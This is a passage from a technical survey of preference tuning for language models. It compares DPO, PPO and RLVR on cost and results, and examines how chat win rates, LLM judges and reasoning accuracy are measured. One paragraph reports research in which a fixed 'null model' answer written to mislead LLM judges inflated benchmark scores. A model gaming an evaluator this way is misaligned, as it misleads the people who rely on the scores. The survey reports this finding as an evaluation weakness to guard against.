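Ivison and colleagues trained a model with DPO on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs in nine hours. PPO took three days, plus about ten hours to train the reward model, or roughly nine times as long in total. Generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. PPO's average score was 1.2 points higher than DPO's. Using UltraFeedback instead of an equally large sample of HH-RLHF had improved DPO's score by 3.2 points with no extra training time, so a developer with a mediocre dataset should probably replace it before changing the algorithm.

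PPO can run much faster when it trains on slightly stale answers. When Ivison and colleagues generated answers to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64, a run took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Refreshing DPO's answers every few updates has a similar benefit, because the model can generate many of them in parallel while training continues. This worked well in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, and it looks like a sensible default for anyone who already has a good reward model.

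Developers can also generate fewer answers. *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOTA, a method for choosing which prompts are worth answering. Earlier selection methods generated answers to every prompt and then discarded most of the answer pairs, which saved training time but not generation time. They also tended to keep pairs with a large gap in reward, even if the model had already learned to prefer the better answer.

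DOTA instead estimates how strongly a pair of answers would change the current model. The exact calculation needs both the current model and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues show that the reference model has little effect when the two models stay close, so the ratio of the answers' probabilities under the current model is enough. DOTA works in rounds and generates answers for only a small subset of the prompts. On three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, it cut computation by a factor of three without reducing performance across 13 tasks. That reduction is relative to online training on every prompt, so online training may still need more computation than DPO on an existing dataset.

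Fresh answers are most clearly worth generating when the feedback is reliable, such as when a program can check the result. This is one reason a recipe like Olmo 3's can use stored pairs for DPO and leave fresh sampling mainly to the RLVR stage that follows. With a learned reward model, the choice of prompts also matters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, runs RLHF on fresh answers and takes only the prompts from HH-RLHF, ignoring the stored answers and labels. The team also tried the more varied prompts of HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, but the reward model couldn't reliably score answers to them. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

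## Conversation: the reported gains and how they are measured

Unlike a maths problem, a request for a holiday plan or a letter of condolence has no answer key, so researchers measure conversational quality by comparing models' answers. Most of the chat results so far have been *win rates*, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A win rate depends on the judge and the opposing model as well as on the model being tested, and the common chat tests use different judges and opponents.

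### Judges and opponents

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a typical human comparison. Crowd workers saw two models' answers to each of 300 prompts and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. On a sample of 50 comparisons, the workers agreed with one another 82% of the time, counting half a point when only one of them called a tie. GPT-4, given the same instructions, agreed with the workers almost as often (78%) and was much faster and cheaper.

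Three of the most widely used chat tests have a language model as the judge. For these, the table gives the settings that Meng and colleagues used:

| | Judge | Opponent | Prompts | Meaning of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | crowd workers or contractors | any model the researchers choose | varies | share of answers preferred |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | none | 80 | average grade from 1 to 10 |
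| AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 805 | win rate; 50% means level with the opponent |
| Arena-Hard | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 500, mostly technical | win rate |
| Chatbot Arena | members of the public | another anonymous model | users' own | rating based on all votes |

On Chatbot Arena, anyone can send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports ratings on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

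A high score against one opponent doesn't guarantee a high rank elsewhere. After SimPO training, Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, well above the 55.0% of a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, the same training moved Gemma from 36th place to 25th, still far from the top.

### The length-controlled win rate

GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by comparing GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. Against the ordinary answers, the concise ones had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%.

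Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt *x*:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here θ is the model's general quality relative to the opponent, and ℓ_m and ℓ_b are the lengths of the model's and the opponent's answers. The standard deviation of that length difference is *s*, and φ measures how much length affects the judge. The last term allows for prompts that the opponent finds easy or hard. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the prompts:

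$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

Suppose θ is −0.5, φ is 1, the prompt is of average difficulty (γ_x = 0), and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The length term is then 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is 57%, compared with 38% without the length term.

The correction narrowed the range of scores between concise and detailed answers from GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Its effect on models trained on preferences was sometimes large. Before the correction, a Mistral model trained with DPO, which returned the best of 16 sampled answers, scored 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. After it, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%.

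Scores still depend somewhat on length after the correction. The June 2023 GPT-4 scored 21.6% with concise answers and 33.8% with detailed ones. Part of that difference may be deserved, because a longer answer can contain more useful information, and this kind of regression can't separate useful detail from padding. The formula also has no term for headings, lists or bold type.

### Olmo 3's scores by stage

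Ettinger and colleagues report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for every stage of Olmo 3 Instruct:

| | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) | After RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 7 billion parameters | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO added 27.5 points to the larger model's score and 21.5 to the smaller one's. If these win rates follow Bradley–Terry, the DPO checkpoints would beat the SFT checkpoints in about 76% and 73% of direct comparisons. Mahadik and colleagues reported 73% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using the same preference data but a different judge. OpenAI's annotators preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline about as often in 2022. The close match is partly luck, since the models and prompts were so different, but a win rate of around three in four seems realistic.

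RLVR then lowered both scores, probably because most of its rewards are for qualities that AlpacaEval doesn't measure. In a separate experiment, the Olmo team applied reinforcement learning to the 7B Think model's SFT checkpoint, using only instructions that a program can check, like those in the IFEval test. The model's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, which is possible because an answer can meet every checkable requirement and still be unpleasant to read.

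AlpacaEval scores stayed high when the team trained on a mixture that included chat prompts graded by a language model. But a mixture doesn't always prevent the loss, since the RLVR stage for Olmo 3 Instruct also used one and AlpacaEval scores still fell. The team accepted some loss because it chose the final checkpoint mainly by its average over many tests, and the same stage greatly improved results on competition maths.

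Even after the drop, both models scored at least 17 points higher than after SFT. RLVR alone doesn't seem to produce this gain. When the team ran RLVR from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints of the 7B Think model, the run that started from the DPO checkpoint stayed ahead on AlpacaEval throughout.

### Judges' liking for length and formatting

A model can raise its win rate by learning whatever habits its judge likes. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured two such preferences in five judge models. For formatting, the judges compared two answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. For length, they compared an answer with a version padded out to about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict was always a tie, so the bias score is the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share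 for the other:

| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The markdown versions might have been easier to read. To check, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the model judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs, and GPT-4o in 53%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the people and most of the model judges is large.

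It is less clear how far this affects AlpacaEval, since none of the five is the GPT-4 Turbo version that judges it. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was nearly neutral on both counts. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that rich formatting and fake references also sway human judges, and that reward models also favour longer answers. The bias can therefore enter during training as well as testing.

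Findings conflict on whether judges favour longer answers. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 21 judges that found almost no bias towards them. The difference may come from the test material, because deliberately padded answers are not much like the longer answers that models normally produce.

### The 100-token limit in Olmo 3

The Olmo team chose the 100-token limit for chat pairs described earlier by training models with several limits and taking the best checkpoint for each. It then compared scores with answer lengths and ran what it calls "vibe tests", in which people try out the models and judge the answers informally. The limit lowered scores on tests where longer answers help, particularly in maths. But the testers almost always preferred the model that gave shorter, more direct answers, and the team put usability first.

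The model with the length limit started RLVR with lower scores than the wordier model without it, but scored higher by the end. Its training was also steadier, and the wordier model showed signs of instability earlier. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the reason is the 8,000-token cap on answers during the 7B model's RLVR stage, since a concise model can fit more useful reasoning into that space.

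Length is unlikely to explain most of Olmo 3's chat gain, because the chat pairs were filtered so that the two responses in each were similar in length, and the AlpacaEval score also corrects for length. Formatting could still explain the gain, because neither the filter nor the correction accounts for it.

### Similar judges in training and testing

GPT-4.1 ranked some of the answers in Olmo 3's preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo judges AlpacaEval 2. If the two models prefer similar answers, preference tuning partly teaches a model to write answers that the AlpacaEval judge prefers. The Olmo team's experiments are consistent with this. Preference data with a newer judge and newer answers raised the AlpacaEval score by 12 points over the older data, while the average over all tests stayed the same. This evidence is only suggestive, because better answers in the newer data could have had the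 same effect.

Swapping the judge is a more direct check. Mahadik and colleagues ranked DPO settings with two judges from different families, Qwen and Google's Gemma, and the two sets of rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 for all but the smallest Qwen3 model. A Qwen model had written many of the chosen answers in the training data, so the Qwen judge might have favoured models that imitated them closely. The Gemma judge's agreement makes this an unlikely explanation for the rankings. However, Mahadik and colleagues point out that the two judges could still share a bias, such as favouring markdown.

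The choice of judge affects the size of a win rate more than it affects the ranking of models. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five models, and all three ranked them in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2% when Claude judged and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged its own answers. A 20-point gain on AlpacaEval is therefore good evidence of an improvement, but the gain might have been 10 or 30 points with another judge.

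### Choosing the best of many attempts

Developers usually train many versions of a model and release the one that scores best, so part of its lead is luck. If nine versions are equally good and each score has a random error of about one point, the highest score will on average be 1.5 points too high. The Olmo team used AlpacaEval, among other tests, to compare preference datasets, so its reported gains on AlpacaEval may include some of this luck. An error of this size could account for one loss function's lead over another, but not for the gains of more than 20 points between SFT and DPO.

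Repeated selection can also favour versions that suit the particular test, and this error doesn't average out. The Olmo team's vibe tests offer some protection because they use neither the benchmark's prompts nor its judge.

Ratings based on public votes can also be inflated. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Chatbot Arena comparisons involving 243 models and found that a few companies could test many private versions and publish only the best result. It counted 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good, the best rating would be about two standard errors too high by chance alone.

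The same companies also got more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received around a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the arena, so this shows how much it helps to practise on similar questions. It doesn't show that the model became better at anything else. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

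A language-model judge can be gamed in a much cruder way. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built a "null model" that returns the same text for every prompt. With text designed to mislead the judge, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, where the best verified model at the time had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Length control slightly raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate because the text was short.

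Ordinary preference tuning is very unlikely to produce such text, and anyone who read the answers would notice it at once. The result is still a good reason to read them, because it shows that a high score from a language-model judge doesn't guarantee that the model has answered the questions.

### Whether judges notice what matters

Researchers usually justify using language models as judges by showing that they agree with people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) argues that this check is too narrow, because a judge can match people's average scores but differ from them on which answers are hard to assess. It also notes that agreement varies widely between datasets and judges. Small judges can agree with people particularly poorly. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), an 8B Llama model and a 7B Qwen model gave stable scores when they judged the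 same answers repeatedly, but their correlations with human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34.

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges respond to changes in content. They made small edits to scientific claims and asked seven judges whether the claims went beyond the evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, length or format, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim too broad or too confident, for example by changing "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins", and human annotators confirmed that the verdict should change. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more confident.

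Overclaiming in science is hard to spot, and the same judges may be better at recognizing an unhelpful answer to an everyday question. But the finding matters for preference tuning because training on people's preferences could plausibly make answers sound more confident than they should, and these judges would often miss that.

Agreement with people may also depend more on presentation than it seems. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only the surface form of two answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. In Soumik's study, the best combination of judge and prompt agreed with a sample of MT-Bench's human labels 71.0% of the time. The two studies may treat ties differently, so the small gap between these figures is not a precise comparison. Still, a judge that relied mainly on presentation could come close to a typical agreement score.

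### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If judges reward presentation, perhaps preference tuning improves little else. Zhou and colleagues made a broader version of this claim in 2023 and called it the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. Applied to preference tuning, the argument has three steps:

1. A model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. Later training only teaches it which formats and style to use with people.
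3. Preference tuning is part of later training, so its gains are gains in style.

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if the first two steps are right, a small number of good examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference tuning, and called the result LIMA. Human judges rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of OpenAI's RLHF-trained DaVinci003 on 65% of prompts, Google's Bard on 58%, Anthropic's Claude on 46% and GPT-4 on 43%.

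These results show that SFT on very little data can produce a decent assistant. They are less informative about preference tuning, because LIMA and DaVinci003 started from different pretrained models. A fair test would be to preference-tune LIMA itself and measure the difference. Ties also count in LIMA's favour in these figures, and people still preferred GPT-4 and Claude on more than half the prompts.

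Factual knowledge probably comes mostly from pretraining. DPO raised Olmo 3 Instruct's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only two to three points at either model size. It is less clear whether abilities also come from pretraining. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a pretrained model fine-tuned on 1,000 LIMA-style examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a specific task. The task-specific examples worked far better on school maths and on questions that need several steps of reasoning, so learning to sound like an assistant was not enough to bring out these abilities.

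Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think this objection relies on a vague reading of the hypothesis. They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well. If *T* is a task, δ a target score and θ the model, the complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target with the model's help:

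$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the model's parameters. On this definition, the hypothesis is that short programs are enough for many tasks that would be very complex without the model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any working program gives an upper limit on it.

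Some of those limits are low. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), the pretrained Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on the school maths test GSM8K. The three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. The smaller pretrained Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score, but after full post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to its score. Post-training made the ability much easier to reach and also raised the best score the researchers could get, although it included training data for GSM8K, which may explain some of the improvement.

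**Later training only changes format and style.** The best-known evidence for this claim comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which compared the next-token choices of pretrained models with those of their fine-tuned versions. They differed in only 5–8% of cases, mostly in stylistic words and safety disclaimers, and more often near the start of an answer. A fixed prompt with a few examples gave pretrained models much of the same behaviour without fine-tuning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work with similar findings.

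The share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the changes matter. In a 400-token answer, 5% is 20 tokens, and one wrong digit can make a calculation wrong. Early tokens have especially large effects because all later tokens depend on them. Starting with "First, list what we know" instead of a number changes only a few of the model's choices, but it may turn a wrong answer into a right one.

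As evidence for this step, the low complexity figures have the same weakness. They show that a model may need very little information to do a task well, but not that the information concerns style. For example, an instruction to work step by step takes a few dozen bytes and can change which problems a model solves.

Olmo 3's results complicate the conclusion that preference tuning only improves style. If style were all that remained to learn and 1,000 examples could teach it, SFT should have been enough, since that stage trained Olmo 3 Instruct on about two million examples. DPO still added more than 20 points on AlpacaEval 2. Either imitation teaches style less well than the hypothesis assumes, or some of the gain is not style. The first explanation is quite plausible, because a contrast between two answers could teach style more effectively than good examples alone, even if the hypothesis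 is right about everything else.

A gain in style can also be worth having. The people who tried Olmo 3 preferred the more concise model even though it scored lower in maths, and they were judging what most users would notice first. The claim that preference tuning changes *only* style is much harder to defend if it also helps models solve problems with checkable answers. Olmo 3's DPO stage raised maths scores, although some of the gain may come from writing out more steps, which could count as either style or ability.

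## Reasoning: the reported gains and how they are measured

Maths problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests can be scored without a judge. A program compares the model's answer with the key or runs its code against the tests, and the score is *accuracy*, the percentage of correct answers. Headings and a confident tone might please a judge, but they don't raise accuracy. Higher accuracy can mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or just that it more often solves problems it could already solve sometimes.

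### Accuracy over repeated samples

Models sample their tokens at random, so they can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. This can change scores on small tests a lot. AIME, an American competition for strong school pupils, has 30 problems a year, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points. If a model had a 60% chance of solving each problem, its score on one pass would have a standard deviation of about 9 points. Averaging 32 passes would reduce that to 1.6.

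Ettinger and colleagues therefore sampled 32 answers to each AIME problem and ten to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a coding test. They also repeated whole evaluations three times on 14 models to measure how much scores varied. The typical standard deviation was 0.5 points for AIME 2024 and 0.3 for LiveCodeBench and MATH, a set of competition problems. It was 0.9 for IFEval and 1.5 for GPQA, a set of hard science questions. AIME scores varied less than in the example because real models solve some problems nearly every time and others almost never. Repeated testing requires a lot of computation, and evaluation took 10–20% of the computing budget while the team was developing its 7B recipe.

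### What pass@k measures

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample has a chance *p* of being right, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 2%, pass@32 is 48% and pass@128 is 92%. Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the correct ones, *c*, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* contains a correct one:

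$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The measure can separate two kinds of training that look identical at *k* = 1. Suppose a test has three problems, and the table gives the chance of solving each in one attempt:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 60% |
| After training that improves selection | 95% | 0% | 0% | 32% | 33% |
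| After training that adds an ability | 60% | 5% | 30% | 32% | 94% |

A rise in pass@*k* only at *k* = 1 suggests that the model has become better at choosing among answers it could already give, while a rise at high *k* suggests a new ability. The second inference is less secure, because pass@*k* can also rise at high *k* on problems the model could already solve. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 10% per attempt, pass@32 rises from 28% to 97%.

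Very high values of *k* also make lucky guesses likely on AIME. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the GSM8K school maths problems that their models rarely got right. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them the reasoning in at least one solution was correct throughout.

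Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained by RLVR. The RLVR models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models matched and then surpassed them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths and science test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RLVR version at *k* = 128. They concluded that current RLVR mostly makes the base model's correct solutions more frequent, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

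*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this conclusion and argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond its base model's when training follows a curriculum. The Olmo team also saw pass@32 on AIME rise when it applied RLVR directly to its base model, although *k* = 32 may be too low to show whether the base model overtakes the trained one at higher *k*.

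### Pairs of right and wrong solutions

Preference pairs built for chat often failed to improve maths performance or made it worse, as Meng and colleagues' GSM8K scores showed. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, instead built pairs based on whether the final answers were correct. Llama 2 70B Chat wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and a program compared the final answers with the answer key. In each pair, the chosen solution had the right answer and the rejected one had a wrong answer, with up to ten pairs per problem. The program didn't check the reasoning, so a chosen solution could contain errors that happened to cancel out.

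The loss was DPO's plus an SFT term on the chosen solution, averaged per token, with a weight of 1. That is over 30 times the weight that worked best in Yuan and colleagues' chat experiments. After each round, the new model wrote fresh solutions for the next one:

| Training of Llama 2 70B Chat | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 |
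| DPO on the pairs, no SFT term | 61.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, one round | 73.1 |
| The same, two rounds | 78.0 |
| The same, four rounds | 81.6 |

The control was SFT on only the chosen solutions. One round of training with the combined loss beat it by 7.9 points, so the wrong solutions clearly helped. Plain DPO also used the wrong solutions but did worse than the control. Changes in the solutions' probabilities may explain these results. SFT made the wrong solutions almost as likely as the right ones, presumably because they share so much text. Plain DPO lowered the probability of the right solutions, which is another case of likelihood displacement. Only the combined loss raised the probability of the right solutions and lowered that of the wrong ones.

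A second round with fresh solutions reached 78.0%, compared with 74.8% from doubling the number of pairs in the first round. The method also raised the MATH score from 12.5% to 20.8%.

Some of this gain was available without training. The starting model scored 70.7% when it answered each question 32 times and its most common answer was counted. The trained model scored higher with a single answer, so training did more than make the model reliably give its most common answer. Training may still have added few new abilities, since a majority vote misses problems that the starting model solves only occasionally.

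The SFT term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) found that adding it made an iterative version of DPO worse, and suggests that it may have narrowed the model's range of answers. It isn't clear why the term helped in Pang and colleagues' experiments but not in these. The math-agent model had already been through three epochs of SFT, which might have made the term redundant, but Pang and colleagues found that it helped just as much after an SFT stage on the chosen solutions (73.1% with it, 60.3% without).

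### Pairs that differ at a single step

The first steps of a wrong solution are usually correct. If the first mistake comes in step 4, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of steps 1 to 3 as well. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating the correct opening steps as part of the prompt and comparing only alternatives for the next step.

In one of their examples, the model has to find the smallest positive number that differs from −2505 by a multiple of 12. The rejected step adds 12 × 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, which leads to a final answer of 6. The chosen step divides −2505 by 12, finds a remainder of −9 and adds 12 to get the correct answer, 3. The rejected approach would also have worked without the arithmetic error, so even a pair this precise can discourage a sound method.

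To build such pairs, they collected the model's wrong solutions and had GPT-4 or a person find the first bad step. The model then continued from the last good step several times, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen step. They found that the model's own corrections worked better than corrections written by people or GPT-4, which the model was unlikely to produce and which were hard for it to learn.

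With about 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised MATH scores from 61.7% to 64.7% for an SFT checkpoint based on Qwen2 72B and from 56.9% to 59.5% for one based on Llama 3 70B, but only from 54.8% to 55.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. These are before-and-after comparisons, and the pairs came from problems that the SFT stage hadn't used, so practice on new problems may account for part of the gain. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) later extended the idea by training a model to score every step automatically, not just the first wrong one.

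### Pairs without an answer key

Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs can be made for any prompt without an answer key, because the larger model's reasoning is always labeled as better, even when it is wrong. Using them to train a reasoning model was unusual, since most open projects had treated preference tuning as a way to match people's tastes and left it out of reasoning training.

Hiss and colleagues, whose pairs consisted of two correct solutions, also measured pass@8:

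| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@8 | Chain sums, pass@1 | Chain sums, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 93.3 | 10.6 | 51.5 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 68.1 | 93.7 | 19.4 | 55.5 |
| DPO, most confident answer chosen | 71.2 | 94.0 | 16.3 | 58.8 |
| DPO, stronger model's choice | 75.5 | 94.9 | – | – |

On GSM8K, DPO with the stronger model's choices added 7.7 points at *k* = 1 and only 1.7 at *k* = 8, but in both cases it removed about a quarter of the remaining failures. The smaller gain at *k* = 8 is therefore weak evidence that DPO mainly improved selection, since there were few failures left to remove. On the sums, SFT did better with one attempt and DPO with eight. SFT seems to have made the model more reliable on sums it could already do, while DPO helped it solve more of them at least occasionally. This result comes from one small model on one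 artificial task.

### Olmo 3's scores by stage

Each cell in the table gives accuracy after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. OMEGA is another maths test, and ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles.

| | Instruct 32B | Instruct 7B | Think 32B | Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 95.6 / 95.9 / 96.2 | 94.4 / 92.4 / 95.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 / 23.3 / 57.9 | 7.2 / 20.4 / 32.5 | 66.2 / 70.7 / 78.1 | 57.6 / 62.7 / 64.6 |
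| OMEGA | 15.5 / 33.3 / 42.2 | 14.4 / 22.8 / 28.9 | 43.1 / 45.2 / 53.4 | 37.8 / 40.5 / 45.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 / 51.1 / 61.7 | 18.0 / 28.4 / 32.9 | 70.5 / 74.5 / 80.1 | 57.9 / 60.6 / 66.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 / 49.6 / 54.7 | 20.0 / 18.8 / 29.5 | 75.8 / 81.9 / 83.3 | 67.8 / 75.1 / 75.2 |
| IFEval | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 83.9 / 80.6 / 93.8 | 77.9 / 75.9 / 88.2 |

DPO improved most of the maths, logic and coding scores. In the 32B Instruct model it nearly tripled the AIME 2025 score and added 14 points on LiveCodeBench. The Think models gained less, partly because they started much higher. In the 7B Think model, DPO raised AIME 2025 by 5 points and LiveCodeBench by 7, but lowered MATH and IFEval by 2 points each. RLVR later raised both scores above their pre-DPO levels.

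The large Instruct gains look less impressive given the models' starting point. Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which at 32 billion parameters scored 66.2% on AIME 2025. Training it to answer directly lowered the score to 8.2%. DPO and RLVR then raised it to 57.9%, still below the original score. Much of this rise probably comes from the model working problems out at length again, rather than from new mathematical ability. The Think models had no such loss to recover from, so their smaller gains are better evidence that preference tuning adds something.

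### DPO as a starting point for RLVR

To find out whether DPO was worth running at all before RLVR, Ettinger and colleagues gave the 7B Think model 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT checkpoint and from the DPO checkpoint:

| | Average of 10 tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
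| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points, RLVR alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the model mostly learns different things from each stage. The 1.4 points that RLVR added after DPO came largely from instruction following, while scores on AIME 2024 and both coding tests fell slightly.

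The repeat measurements described above imply a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for an average over these ten tests, so the differences are much larger than evaluation noise. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and a second could have given a different result. A third of DPO's 2.2-point advantage after RLVR also comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the ten tests. Nobody ran DPO after RLVR, so the experiment shows that DPO is a useful starting point for RLVR, but not that running DPO first is the best order.

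The advantage depended on the task. On OMEGA, which the RLVR data targeted directly, the runs from both starting points finished with about the same score. On AIME 2025, the run from the SFT checkpoint nearly caught up with the other. The SFT run finished ahead on only two of the ten tests in the average, IFEval and ZebraLogic, and by half a point or less.

The team also plotted pass@k on AIME 2024 and 2025 before and after DPO, for every *k* up to 32. The DPO model was ahead throughout, although its next-token choices had become less varied, which would normally hurt at high *k*. Ettinger and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO expanded what the model can solve. The result is evidence against the pattern in which training makes a model more reliable on some problems but less able to solve others. But the curve would look the same if DPO had raised the success rate per attempt from 1%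 to 10% on problems the model could already sometimes solve, and the crossovers in Yue and colleagues' experiments often came at higher values of *k*. Testing both checkpoints at *k* = 1,024 would be more conclusive.

### Other explanations for the gains

**Longer answers.** Limiting length in the chat pairs lowered Olmo 3 Instruct's maths scores, so length affects these results. Writing out more steps is one way to get more problems right, and a program that checks the final result gives no credit for extra words, so length isn't a bias here as it is with a chat judge. Longer answers do make a gain less valuable, because a model that writes twice as much costs about twice as much to run, and sampling the SFT checkpoint several times might have given part of the same benefit. The published evaluations allow every checkpoint up to 32,768 tokens per answer and don't correct for how many it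 used. Length is a less likely explanation for the Think models' gains, because they already wrote very long reasoning after SFT.

Some of the gains may come from knowledge held by Qwen3 32B, the model that wrote the chosen answers. It was better than the Olmo 3 Think checkpoints at several tasks, and distillation is the one method that Yue and colleagues found could expand the range of problems a model solves. The pattern of gains partly fits this explanation. Before DPO, the 32B Think model trailed Qwen3 32B by 14 points on LiveCodeBench, and it gained 6 points after DPO. On MATH, the two models started level and the Think model gained almost nothing, though its score of 95.6% left little room for improvement anyway.

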